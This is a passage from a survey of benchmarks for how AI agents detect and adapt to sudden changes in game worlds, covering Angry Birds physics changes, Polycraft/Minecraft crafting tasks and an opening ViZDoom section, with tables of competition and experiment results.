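An agent can still get a high PTI without adapting if it was better than the baseline from the start. Suppose a change cuts the agent's pass rate from 80% to 40% and the baseline's from 40% to 20%. The PTI is 0.67, although both lost half their performance and neither may have adapted. A better control is the same agent with its learning switched off. NovPhy allows this comparison for two types of deep reinforcement learning agent. Each comes in a frozen version, a version that keeps training after the change, and a version with an extra component for adapting.

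Even a well-matched control doesn't show how an agent kept its score up. Holder and colleagues report that some agents that couldn't adapt did well because their way of playing didn't depend on what had changed. Pinto and colleagues therefore also compare an agent's performance on the first and last of the changed tasks. Improvement is a sign of learning, but a lack of improvement could mean that the agent never adapted, adapted immediately, or never needed to adapt.

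The scores also depend on how hard the change is. In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) define difficulty as how much harder the familiar task becomes after the change, and report that their estimates fit the results of agents designed to cope with novelty. But Holder and colleagues concluded from the whole programme that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities, and that there is still no clear way to measure it in advance. One agent can therefore get a better average score than another simply because of which changes the testers picked.

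### Why it is hard to test detection and adaptation together

NovPhy's changes test adaptation well because they stop the old solution from working, but this also makes them easy to detect from the agent's first failures. An agent that normally passes 90% of levels has only a one in 1,000 chance of failing three particular levels in a row. It can therefore report a change after three failures with little risk of a false alarm, even if it hasn't identified what changed.

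An agent can reliably detect a change from a drop in its pass rate only if it normally plays well. One that normally passes half of its levels will fail three in a row one time in eight, so it has to wait longer or accept more false alarms. That may be why NovPhy's rule-based agents, which look for such a drop, had trouble detecting changes. None of them had a CDT, the share of trials detected correctly, above 65% for any type of change. An agent that shot at random scored 55% for one type, so even a CDT of about half can be mostly luck.

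In separate detection trials where the old solution still works, the pass rate does not measure adaptation, because the agent can pass by playing as before. The Monopoly agent in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* missed about a quarter of the changes, but its win rate did not always fall when it missed one. Some of the missed changes may not have required it to play differently.

An agent or a person can also adapt without detecting the change, so a good AP is not evidence that the agent detected it. In one NovPhy scenario, a stronger updraft required players to aim slightly differently, and volunteers who didn't report the change did as well as those who did. Holder and colleagues likewise found that performance after a change did not directly depend on accurate detection. In the programme's final phase, agents also had to identify the type of change, but this did not help them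 much in adapting.

When the agent is a language model, researchers can look for the missing steps in its record of reasoning and actions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed and a revised one succeeded. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then read the records and marked whether the agent had recognised the change, diagnosed its cause and revised its strategy. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. However, the judge may have been better at following GPT-5.5's reasoning than Grok-4.20's, because it was based on GPT-5.5.

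## Angry Birds: changes to physics and objects

Angry Birds tests whether an agent can cope when the physics of its world changes. A player who knows how birds fly and blocks fall can aim well, but that knowledge becomes unreliable if the wood gets bouncier or the birds leave the slingshot faster. Often the change isn't visible on the screen, so the agent can discover it only by shooting and watching what happens.

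The game already had a research community when SAIL-ON began. Researchers have held the AIBIRDS competition every year since 2012, mostly alongside IJCAI, a major AI conference. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* describes the competition's goal as building agents that play new levels at least as well as the best human players. In the ordinary contest, agents get 30 minutes per round to play eight unseen levels. In 2021 the organisers added a novelty track, in which the game changes partway through.

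### What the agent sees and does

The commercial game's code is not public, so researchers use Science Birds, an open-source copy. Xue and colleagues modified it so that testers can insert changes and record what agents report. A level contains a slingshot, pigs, fixed platforms, and blocks of wood, ice or stone. Birds, pigs and blocks lose health points when they collide and disappear when they have none left. The agent passes the level if it kills every pig with the birds provided.

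An agent can request either a 480 by 640 pixel colour image or the symbolic state, which gives each object's outline, colour and identity number. It can track a block without image recognition by requesting the symbolic state repeatedly while a bird is in the air. Neither format includes mass, friction or bounciness, which *NovPhy* notes that people cannot observe directly in the real world either.

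The agent's only action is to shoot a bird. It chooses where to release the bird and, if the bird has a special power, when to tap the screen to activate it, but it cannot otherwise affect the shot. A tap makes a yellow bird speed up, for example, and splits a blue one into three.

Each shot is therefore also a test of how objects behave. If a block slides further than expected, it may have become more slippery, or the bird may have hit it harder. The agent may need another shot to tell which, leaving one fewer bird to use against the pigs. A level provides only a few birds, and in a trial the agent gets one attempt at each level.

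Xue and colleagues supply 12 sample changes for practice. One raises the red bird's bounciness from 0.3 to 0.9, and another triples the health points of wooden blocks. A third doubles the score for destroying wood. Nothing looks or moves differently after this change, so an agent can notice it only by watching its score. Others change what the agent sees, for example by turning the picture grey or rotating it 180 degrees.

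### How hard hidden changes are to find

A shot reveals a change only if the altered property affects what happens. If stone has become more slippery, a stone block that drops straight down behaves as before, so the player has to make one slide to detect the change. Extra bounciness shows when blocks collide. The altered block may also be out of the birds' reach. How hard a change is to detect therefore depends on the level's layout as well as on the change itself.

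*The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* turns this idea into a measure. A program lists the objects that a bird can hit directly and estimates which other objects would fall, slide or tip over as a result of each hit. It then checks whether an altered object would move in a way that gives the change away. Let N be the number of objects within reach, and n the number that would reveal the change if hit. The share of targets that reveal nothing is

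M = (N − n) / N.

If M is 1, no shot can reveal the change yet, so the program simulates the shot that would move the most relevant objects and recalculates M for the next bird. It stops when M falls below 1 or the birds run out, then divides the sum of the M values by the number of birds. The result is the difficulty for a player who picks targets at random. For a player who always takes the most informative shot, the program counts the shots before the one that reveals the change and divides by the number of birds. The final difficulty is the average of the two.

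Suppose a level has three birds and five objects within reach, two of which would reveal the change if hit. The first number is (3/5)/3 = 0.2. If the best shot reveals the change at once, the second number is 0, and the difficulty is 0.1. In another level with three birds, no target reveals the change at first, but after the best opening shot, one target in four does. The first number is (1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.58. If the second bird hits that target, the second number is 1/3, and the difficulty is about 0.46.

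To check the measure against people, the researchers recruited 20 volunteers, who practised on ten normal levels as often as they liked and then played 15 changed levels once each. In some levels pigs fell more slowly, in others wood was four times as bouncy, and in the rest stone had five times as many health points. The researchers had generated 100 levels for each change and sorted them into easy, medium and hard thirds. Players detected all three changes most often in the easy levels and least often in the hard ones. Every player noticed the slow-falling pigs in the easy levels, and nobody did in the hard ones.

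The number of shots players needed fitted the predictions less well. With the tougher stone, they took fewer shots in the medium levels than in the easy ones, partly because some players had noticed the change but kept firing to make sure. The measure behind the predictions also does not distinguish a doubled mass from a tripled one, although the larger change should be easier to see, and it assumes that players know exactly how objects normally move. Still, the experiment shows that the same change can be obvious in one level and practically undetectable in another, even for people.

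### The 2021 and 2022 competitions

In the first novelty track, the six teams' agents faced each change in ten trials. The organisers kept the six changes secret and grouped them by type:

- New classes of object: an egg-shaped object that costs the player 10,000 points when hit, and a bird that slides along the ground.
- Changed attributes: red pigs, and red birds that leave the slingshot with more force.
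- Changed representations: a game turned upside down, so that agents have to shoot downwards, and a picture with its red and blue values swapped.

An agent earned points only in levels where it killed every pig. The table shows each agent's points in the changed games (in millions), the share of trials in which it correctly detected the change, and the average number of changed games it needed to detect it.

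| Agent | Trials detected | Games needed | New classes | Changed attributes | Changed representations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 25.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 17.7 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 19.5 |

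CIMARRON, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, won on points. OpenMIND, from Smart Information Flow Technologies, won the detection award. HYDRA detected the change in more trials than OpenMIND, but the award also took speed into account, and HYDRA needed almost ten games to detect the change.

A high score after a change is weak evidence that an agent has adapted. BamBirds, from the University of Bamberg, scored highest on the new classes of object, but its detection score there corresponds to one correct detection in 20 trials. It had won the ordinary contest in 2019, so it may have been a strong player whose usual shots still worked. Its lead over CIMARRON was only about 5%, and with the other types of change it earned less than half as many points as CIMARRON.

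OpenMIND showed the reverse pattern on the changed representations. It got the highest possible detection score by reporting the change at the first changed game in every trial, but it earned fewer points there than any other agent except Shiro. An agent can easily detect that the game has been turned upside down or its colours swapped and still not know how to aim.

The ranking used only the points from changed games, so it can't separate skill from adaptation. *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments* (Xue, 2024) reports pass rates before and after each of seven changes from the 2022 competition. Each agent played 40 trials per change, with 40 changed games in each trial. OpenMIND, the official champion that year, passed more than 80% of levels before the change and more than 40% after it. By the end of the trials, it did better than every other agent when the slingshot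 was twice as tall or a green, egg-like object resembled a pig, but it did badly on the other changes.

CIMARRON's pass rate fell less than HYDRA's when the game changed, but then declined gradually as the trial went on. Its way of playing seems to have worked despite many of the changes, but it doesn't seem to have learned much from them. DataLab, which once won the ordinary contest and has no means of adapting, fell from about 30% to below 20%.

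Xue also tested NAPPING, an add-on for reinforcement-learning agents that replaces only the choices that have stopped working. Two agents with it passed more than 90% of normal levels, fell below 40% immediately after the change, and returned to about 80% by the end of the trial. This was the clearest recovery among the agents Xue compared. However, Xue developed NAPPING and had helped launch the novelty track, so the test was less independent than the one the outside teams took.

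For one change in this set, the organisers replaced the outline of each object in the symbolic state with a circle drawn around it. A simple adaptive agent crashed before it could learn anything about the game, because its code was written to read a list of corners.

### Eight changes in five physical situations

Competition levels mix many kinds of shot, so it can be hard to tell why an agent failed. NovPhy tests each change in five situations. The player has to destroy a pig with a single force or with several, roll a round object into it, drop something onto it, or slide something into it. For each combination of change and situation, the researchers designed a level by hand, along with a matching level without the change. A program then varied the positions of the objects and added others as distractions.

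The normal game in NovPhy includes a patch of air turbulence that pushes objects upwards. Three of the changes involve moving air: a new fan blows objects sideways, the updraft gets stronger, or it reverses and pushes objects down. In another change, round wooden objects become magnetic, repelling one another and attracting everything else, so in the rolling levels a wooden ball can help draw a stone ball up a ramp. Another change adds a storm that starts only after the first bird dies, so a player may have to waste that bird and aim the next one at an object that the wind will carry to the pig.

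The 11 agents included three rule-based players from past AIBIRDS competitions, a player that shoots at random, and Naive Adapt, which tries combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one works. The other six were frozen, still-training and NAPPING versions of two deep reinforcement-learning agents, DQN and a "relational" agent with an extra component for relationships between objects. The researchers first trained all six on normal levels of the same type as the test levels.

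The 47 volunteers were aged 20 to 35, and none was an experienced player. The table compares their asymptotic performance (AP) with that of some of the agents. AP is the pass rate over the last changed levels of a trial, averaged over the five situations.

| Change | People | Frozen DQN | DQN that keeps training | DQN with NAPPING | Relational agent with NAPPING | Best rule-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
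| Pink pig or block (objects) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| New fan (agents) | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Stronger updraft (actions) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Magnetic wood (interactions) | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Slingshot on the right (relations) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Inverted gravity (environments) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
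| Updraft becomes downdraft (goals) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Storm after first bird (events) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The frozen agent, which serves as a control, still passed 65% of levels after an object turned pink, so most of the agents' success with that change needed no adaptation. With the fan, the frozen DQN passed 6% of levels. Ordinary training raised this to only 21%, probably because 40 levels are far too few for an agent that learns by adjusting its whole network. With NAPPING it reached 73%. The agent, its training and its levels were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that a targeted method of adapting can work much faster than retraining.

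Both agents with NAPPING beat people on the magnetic wood, with APs of 0.75 and 0.72 against 0.69. The differences are small compared with the margins of error NovPhy reports, about 0.15 for the agents and 0.07 for people. The comparison also favours the agents, because they practised on 20 changed levels before the 20 that count towards their AP, while people practised on only two before the two that count. In their first four changed levels, neither agent did as well as people.

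People may have struggled with the magnets more because the shots were hard to aim than because they didn't understand how the magnets worked. They scored lower on levels that required a very accurate shot, including several of the magnet levels. People have to aim by eye, whereas an agent that has found the right target can use a program to calculate the shot.

With the storm, the agents with NAPPING scored slightly lower than the frozen ones: 21% against 27% for DQN, and 20% against 29% for the relational agent. Naive Adapt scored 0%. The agents probably didn't adapt because wasting the first bird achieves nothing by itself, so an agent that judges each shot by its immediate result is unlikely to learn to do it.

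The agents also struggled more with some situations than others. DQN with NAPPING had an average AP of 0.55 to 0.59 for rolling, falling and sliding, but only 0.11 for levels that needed several forces, where people scored 0.87. These averages understate how well it adapted to six of the eight changes, because every agent scored almost zero on the other two. An agent that handled those six perfectly would still average only 0.75.

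People detected the change in 96% of trials, usually at the first changed level. They were slightly slower to detect the altered updrafts and the magnets, which they could not see until something moved. The rule-based agents detect change by watching for a drop in their pass rate. The researchers tried several settings of the detection program and kept the one that gave each agent the highest detection rate in the test itself, so the published figures probably overstate how well these agents detect change. Even with the best setting, Datalab, the best-known of these agents, correctly detected the change in only 27% of trials after the slingshot moved, although it failed every level.

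### The aiming tool that worked only in the normal game

Moving the slingshot to the right side was one of the easiest changes for people, who passed 97% of the levels that counted towards AP, while the agents passed none. With inverted gravity, people passed 92% and no agent passed more than 3%.

NovPhy traces both failures to a program the researchers supplied with the testbed. An agent gives the program a target, such as a pig or a block, and the program calculates where to release the bird to hit it. The calculation is correct only under normal conditions, with the slingshot on the left and gravity pulling down. When the slingshot is on the right, the bird has to fly from right to left, and when gravity is inverted, its path curves upward.

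The learning agents could change which object they aimed at, but not how the program turned that choice into a shot. More practice would not have helped, because no target they could choose led to the right release point. The random agent picked release points in every direction without using the program. On inverted gravity it scored 0.03, more than any of the agents that tried to aim.

These zeros are therefore weak evidence of whether DQN or NAPPING can learn from a reversal of gravity. They show that a complete system can fail because one fixed part depends on conditions that no longer hold. The fault would also be serious in a robot that can adapt its choice of goals but uses a fixed calculation to move its arm.

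Letting agents adjust their aim may be a partial remedy. In trials with the taller slingshot from the 2022 competition, Xue let the agents with NAPPING shift their point of aim up or down by 15, 25 or 35 pixels to make up for errors in the aiming program, and they recovered their earlier pass rate. A 35-pixel shift could not have reversed a shot's direction, but it gave the agents some control over the step that had gone wrong. NovPhy recommends that future agents depend less on the supplied program.

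### Vision-language models and hidden physics

Vision-language models, which process images and text, can play Angry Birds without any training on the game. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 34 levels from the first chapter of the commercial game. Each model received a screenshot, a list of the remaining birds and the history of earlier shots, and returned an angle and a power for the next shot. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 14 levels, compared with 22 for a non-expert human player and six for a program that shot at random.

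When the models won, they often earned about as many stars per level as the person, so some of their shots were good. They had more trouble predicting how a structure would collapse and planning a second shot around the wreckage from the first. They also learned slowly from failure. In PHYRE, another set of puzzles in the same collection, the player places a ball so that two objects end up touching. Most models solved fewer than 4% of these puzzles on the first attempt, and the best reached only about 23% with repeated attempts.

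Xu and colleagues left the physics of Angry Birds unchanged, so their experiment measures ordinary play rather than adaptation. The models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the gap between models and people may have narrowed since. The results show that a test with changed physics would also need a phase with normal physics for comparison, because a model that fails after the change may have been failing before it.

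Newer studies test how language models investigate unfamiliar physics, though not in Angry Birds. In *MaD Physics* (2026), four Gemini models gathered data in simulated environments and could write and run Python code to analyse it. Stronger models generally did better, and models did better on many tasks when instructed to collect data systematically. But Gemini 3 Flash made inaccurate predictions even when the physics was normal, which suggests that part of the difficulty is drawing conclusions from measurements, not just coping with unexpected physics.

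*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) comes closer to the hidden changes in Science Birds. A model experiments with objects in a simulated scene that may follow an extra law, and has to identify and verify that law. In one scene gravity rises and falls by 30% in a regular cycle, and in another red spheres attract each other. A control scene follows ordinary physics, so a model that always reports an extra law will be wrong there. Unlike an agent in an uninformed trial, the model is told from the start that there may be an extra law, and it gets a clue. It still has to choose the right experiment. In one scene, an extra braking force acts only on objects above a certain speed, so a model that never pushes anything hard will not detect it.

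## Minecraft: changes to objects, recipes and other characters

Making something in Minecraft takes dozens of actions that depend on one another, while an Angry Birds level takes only a few shots. The player needs wood to make a tool, and the tool to get the next material. A change can therefore stop the agent halfway through a plan that used to work, and the agent has to find out which step failed and what could replace it.

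The SAIL-ON teams used the Polycraft World AI Lab to test how AI adapts to unexpected change. Goss and colleagues built the lab on Polycraft World, a modified version of Minecraft that adds more than 5,000 materials, items and machines to the game. The developers of Polycraft World originally made it to teach materials science and polymer chemistry.

### Commands, costs and observations

The agent plays by sending text commands, one per tick of the game's clock. The same commands work in every task.

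| Purpose | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Moving | Step one block, turn in steps of 15 degrees, tilt its view, teleport to a block or character |
| Sensing | Request a picture of the screen, the full symbolic state, or one part of it, such as the recipes, its inventory or what other characters have done |
| Acting | Break, place or collect blocks; select and use items; craft; trade |
| Managing the trial | Report a change, give up on a game |

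Goss and colleagues gave each command a cost based on their estimate of the action's complexity. Teleporting spares the agent from finding a path, but its cost still depends on distance, so teleporting ten blocks has ten times the cost of stepping one block. Crafting has a higher cost when the recipe uses more items, and the cost of breaking a block depends on the block and the tool. A game ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up, runs out of time or exceeds a total cost of 1,000,000.

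The reply to each command shows whether the command succeeded and gives an error message if it failed. In an informed trial, the reply also shows whether the current game is normal or changed, while in an uninformed trial it shows only "Uninformed" in place of this information. An agent that reports a change can add its confidence, from 0 to 100, and the level of the novelty hierarchy it thinks the change belongs to.

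Agents can use the picture, the symbolic state or both, but requesting pictures slows the game down. Minecraft normally runs at 20 ticks per second. On a test computer, Goss and colleagues ran it at about 550 ticks per second without pictures, but at only about 73 when the agent requested a picture in the default format at every tick.

### How much the agent still has to explore

The sensing commands give an agent much of the information it would otherwise have to explore to find. Besides the map and the inventory, the full symbolic state includes the recipes. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) explain in *NovelCraft*, a dataset of Polycraft games, that the state even includes objects outside the player's view. An agent in an open field can therefore teleport to a tree without first looking for one, and it can read a new recipe without experimenting at the crafting table.

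The commands don't give the agent full information about how its actions work. If trees stop yielding rubber, or a trader refuses to deal with anyone standing too close, the agent has to discover this by trying the action and seeing it fail. A changed recipe therefore mainly tests whether the agent rereads the recipe list and revises its plan, while a change in an action's effect also tests whether the agent can investigate.

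*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of access helps in ordinary Minecraft. Many language-model agents there use ready-made tools that can locate an ore the agent has never seen, even behind solid rock. The researchers ran the same agents in the same worlds with full access, where the tools had data on every block in the area around the agent, and with limited access, where they had data only on what the agent had seen or touched. Even with limited access, the agent could see in all directions and recognised every block perfectly. Three mid-sized language models found a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with full access and in 32% to 40% with limited access.

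In a separate task of collecting as many kinds of item as possible, full access increased the number of items that depended on underground resources by 27% to 93%, but the number gathered on the surface by only 7% to 15%. So Polycraft's symbolic state probably matters less in an open field, where the trees are visible, than in its later arenas with separate rooms.

### The pogo-stick task

The agent starts in a grass field of 30 by 30 blocks, enclosed by unbreakable walls, with five trees and one crafting table. It has to make a pogo stick:

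1. Break part of a tree to get logs.
2. Craft each log into four planks, and pairs of planks into four sticks.
3. Go to the crafting table and make a tree tap from planks and sticks.
4. Place the tap against a tree that is still standing.
5. Collect rubber from the tap.
6. Return to the table and combine the rubber with planks and sticks to make the pogo stick.

Feeney and colleagues put the full plan at roughly 60 actions, even when moving any distance counts as one. The agent has to stop two blocks from the tree before placing the tap, because at one block it would be standing where the tap needs to go. It also has to leave a tree standing, or it will have no source of rubber.

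Suppose the recipe for the pogo stick changes. A planner with the old recipe completes the first five steps and fails at the sixth. It then has to request the current recipes, correct the requirements of the crafting action and search for a new plan from its current state. It may need to go back for more wood or find an ingredient it has never used. If it checks the recipes at the start of every game, it can avoid the wasted trip.

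A missing resource can affect several steps at once. Feeney and colleagues point out that if some trees no longer yield rubber, the agent should cut those down for wood and save the others for the tap. Moving the tap to another tree after a failure may not work if the agent has already cut down the only trees that still produce rubber. Goel and colleagues' NovelGym, a simplified version of the task, includes a more severe change in which there are no trees and the agent has to get its logs from traders.

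Later versions of the Polycraft task add traders and competitors. A competitor that takes a resource can ruin the agent's plan even though every action still has its expected effect. The agent can recover by observing the world again and planning with what is left. If this happens in game after game, the agent also needs to predict the competitor's behaviour and plan for it, perhaps by collecting the scarce resource first.

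Replanning is not enough when the agent doesn't know what a new object does. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a planner with reinforcement learning to handle this case. In the paper's example, a new kind of tree appears, and rubber can be extracted only from a tap placed in front of it. The agent follows its old plan until the extraction has no effect. It then learns by trial and error from that step, favouring the new objects, the new actions and the action that failed. It stops when it has the rubber or reaches any other state from which the planner can complete the task. In this case, it learns to stand a block away from the new tree, place the tap and extract the rubber. The agent saves what it has learned and uses it whenever the old step fails again.

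### The navigation task

Polycraft's other task is HUGA (short for "hunter-gatherer"), the four-room arena where Goss and colleagues' agent carried an object to a target in about 94% of games with unfamiliar layouts. This success rate measures generalisation rather than adaptation.

The agent's design would limit its ability to adapt. It learned from screenshots. One neural network finds the object, another finds the target, and a program switches between them when the agent picks up the object. If the agent first needed a key to open a locked door, neither network would have learned to look for the key. Goss and colleagues have since added keys, traps, and helpful and hostile characters to the arena, but the 94% comes from the simpler version.

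### Detecting new objects from pictures and text

Feeney and colleagues recorded hundreds of pogo-stick games, saving a picture and the symbolic state after every action. In some games they made one of 53 changes, 51 of which added an object, such as a jukebox or a block of TNT, that had no effect on the task. Those 51 changes would fail the relevance filter for tests of adaptation, but they can still be used to test detection.

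A new object is trivial to detect in the symbolic state, because its name has never appeared before, but it was very hard to detect in the pictures. Objects were often small, half hidden or at the edge of the screen, even after the researchers removed pictures in which the change took up less than 1% of the image. They trained five detectors on normal pictures and tested them on 44 unfamiliar changes. The best detector overall gave a changed picture a higher novelty score than a normal one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

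The detectors are too weak for an agent that has to decide whether to raise an alarm. When the researchers set them to catch 95% of the changed pictures, even the one with the fewest false alarms flagged 78% of the normal pictures. When the researchers instead required 80% of alarms to be correct, no detector caught more than 3% of the changed pictures.

To compare pictures and text fairly, the researchers hid the new names in the symbolic state and used four changes that affect play: fences around trees, a more productive kind of tree, a helpful supplier and a thief. Their symbolic detector predicted each state from the previous ones and treated large errors as signs of a change. This time they scored whole games. The picture and text detectors each distinguished changed games from normal ones about 82% of the time, and a combination of the two did so 85% of the time.

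With the threshold set so that 95% of alarms were correct, the combined detector caught 75% of the changed games, compared with 66% for pictures alone and 5% for text alone. But it raised a false alarm in 22% of the normal games. 95% of its alarms were correct only because the test contained nearly six changed games for every normal one. If a trial began with ten normal games and the errors were independent, this detector would reach the change without a false alarm only about 8% of the time.

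### Why researchers built simpler grid versions

Reinforcement learning takes many training steps, and Minecraft runs slowly. The learning agents in NovelGym trained for 4 million steps before any change was introduced. That many steps would take more than two days at Minecraft's normal speed of 20 commands per second, or about 15 hours at 73 commands per second. Researchers also have to repeat the training to average out chance differences between runs, and learning a three-dimensional game would probably require more steps.

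Researchers built flat worlds of square cells so that agents could practise much faster than in Minecraft. NovelGridworlds, which the RAPid-Learn experiments used, keeps the trees, crafting table and pogo stick. NovGrid has keys, doors and lava, and its changes can be applied to many existing grid games. NovelGym also includes the pogo stick and lets researchers test planners, learning agents and combinations of the two in the same world. Agents in these worlds don't have to see or move in three dimensions, so the worlds test how an agent revises its behaviour more than how it perceives a change.

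In NovGrid, the agent can't observe the change directly and has to experience it, according to a later account, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025). In a trial run by Balloch and colleagues, an ordinary learning agent practised for 500,000 steps in a small room where one key opened the door. Then only the other key worked. The agent's average reward dropped to 0.05 and took about 300,000 more steps to level off at 0.8. This was below its earlier level, although the new solution was no longer than the old one.

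### NovelGym's results before and after a change

Goel and colleagues simplified the pogo-stick task to 13 steps and gave the agent a tree tap and an iron pickaxe at the start. They compared two kinds of agent. The hybrid agent makes a plan and uses the RAPid-Learn method to learn a replacement for any step that fails. The other agent uses only reinforcement learning and, after the change, continues training from what it already knows. Both succeeded in every game before the change.

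Four of the changes made the task harder. In one, trees could be cut only with an axe. In another, the trader would deal only with an agent standing one cell away. In the third, fences surrounded the trees, and in the fourth, the crafting table was on fire and the agent had to fetch a bucket of water. The figures in the table are averages over ten runs.

| Change | Success just after: hybrid | Success just after: learning only | Steps to adapt: hybrid | Steps to adapt: learning only | Final success: hybrid | Final success: learning only |
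|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | 31% | 0% | 68,000 | 114,000 | 100% | 97% |
| Trader | 50% | 6% | 96,000 | 351,000 | 96% | 96% |
| Fence | 59% | 0% | 66,000 | 702,000 | 95% | 92% |
| Fire | 0% | 0% | 252,000 | 127,000 | 95% | 96% |

The hybrid agent adapted faster to three of the four changes, most likely because it kept the steps that still worked and had to relearn only one part of the task. Goel and colleagues write that hybrid agents were faster for every change, but in their figures the hybrid agent took about twice as long to adapt to the fire. Finding the bucket may have been difficult because the solution began far from the step that failed.

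The hybrid agent's solutions were also less efficient. After adapting to the fence, it needed about 169 more steps per game than before the change, compared with 91 for the agent that only learned. It was also the less efficient of the two after the other three changes. The hybrid agent would therefore do better in an evaluation based only on speed of recovery, but could do worse in one that measures the quality of the final solution.

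A fifth change made the task easier by adding a chest with all the ingredients for a pogo stick. The hybrid agent ignored the chest because its old plan still worked and it starts learning only after a failure. The learning-only agent kept succeeding and finished about three steps sooner, a small gain because the chest makes most of the 13 steps unnecessary.

Even the fastest recovery in the table would be too slow for a standard Polycraft trial, which has only 100 games, including the normal ones. The hybrid agent took about 42,000 steps to adapt to the fence, or at least 106 games at the limit of 400 steps each. The step counts in the table are higher because they also include at least 24,000 steps in which the agent had to show that its recovery was stable.

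### Minecraft benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Recent Minecraft research has mostly tested whether agents can do many different tasks or learn how the game works, rather than whether they can cope when the game changes during play. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest collection of tasks, Minecraft Universe, which has 3,452 tasks in unmodified Minecraft, from mining and fighting to building and trading. A language model varies the starting conditions, such as the weather, the terrain and the player's equipment, but the rules stay the same throughout.

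That variety can still expose brittle skills. The researchers tested GROOT, an agent that learns a task from a video, on easy and hard versions of six tasks. Its average progress score was 0.50 on the easy versions and 0.36 on the hard ones. Its score for sleeping in a bed fell from 0.85 to 0.50 when the bed was inside a house instead of on an open plain. In the house, the agent sometimes opened a chest or walked out. This was a failure to generalise, not a failure to adapt to change, because beds worked as they always had and the agent had not learned to find and use one reliably.

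Three other benchmarks come closer to parts of the problem, though none requires the agent to give up a rule that worked earlier in the same trial. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) tests whether experience from one task helps an agent with a later task. It resets the world between tasks, so the agent can carry over what it has learned but not its tools. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), agents run experiments on the game's mechanics and use the results to build working devices from redstone, Minecraft's version of electrical wiring. In *PillagerBench* (2025), teams of language-model agents compete with instructions that leave out some mechanics. But a failed action can return a message that the agent needs two more pieces of wheat to make bread, which practically gives it the recipe.

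Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, used a text version of the game and changed which ingredients items require and whether the player has to mine, craft or smelt to get them. They made these changes before the agent started, so it had no switch from normal to new rules to detect. But the new rules contradicted the agent's prior knowledge of Minecraft, which came from its language model. By DARPA's definition, that makes the rules novelties, even though they never changed during the experiment.

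The agent XENON counts which actions have succeeded and failed for each item, instead of relying on the language model to correct itself. If mining, crafting and smelting all fail repeatedly, XENON treats its list of ingredients as wrong and tries ingredients that worked for similar items. With the most heavily altered rules, it learned the correct requirements for 97% of 67 items, the same share as in the normal game. When the language model revised the ingredients instead, the share fell from 57% in the normal game to 30% with altered ingredients. When the language model revised the actions, the share fell from 93% in the normal game to 12% with altered actions.

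The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is small and now old, so its failure to adapt is weak evidence about today's best models. The success of XENON's record-keeping is more informative, because XENON used the same model. Like the hybrid agents in NovelGym, XENON used failures to find the faulty part of its knowledge and kept the rest.

In a shared world, changes can also come from other players rather than testers. For *PLAICraft*, He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing together in a single Minecraft world that ran for two years without a reset, and released 5,525 hours of play by 232 of them. Players built bases, formed teams and sometimes stole from one another, so someone returning after a break could find their surroundings changed. The accompanying AI tests cover object recognition, spatial awareness, language and long-term memory, but not how an agent responds when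 the rules change.

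## ViZDoom: changes to a fast first-person game

When an action fails in Minecraft, the agent can usually stop, read the error message and try something else. In ViZDoom, an enemy may be shooting at the agent while it decides what to do next. The agent sees the game from a first-person view and fights with limited health and ammunition.

In *ViZDoom* (2016), Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues introduced the platform for agents that learn from the screen image. They criticised earlier work on shooters for giving agents the positions of walls, enemies and items. The image is harder to use because it shows only part of the scene. A second paper, also titled *ViZDoom* (2018), gives the field of view as 90 to 110 degrees, so the agent can't see an enemy behind it. In one standard scenario, the agent stands in the middle of a round room and can only turn and shoot. Up to five enemies at a time approach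 from the wall, and new ones replace those the agent kills. Its ammunition eventually runs out, so each missed shot shortens the time it can defend itself. *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) describes contests in 2016 and 2017 in which programs had to explore, navigate and fight using only the screen image.

ViZDoom can also test reaction speed. In one mode, the game runs at a constant 35 frames per second, so an agent that takes more than about 29 milliseconds to act misses frames. In another, the game waits for the agent's decision. Kempka and colleagues consider this second mode more useful for reinforcement learning, so even agents that play from screen images often face no time pressure.

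### Washington State University's version

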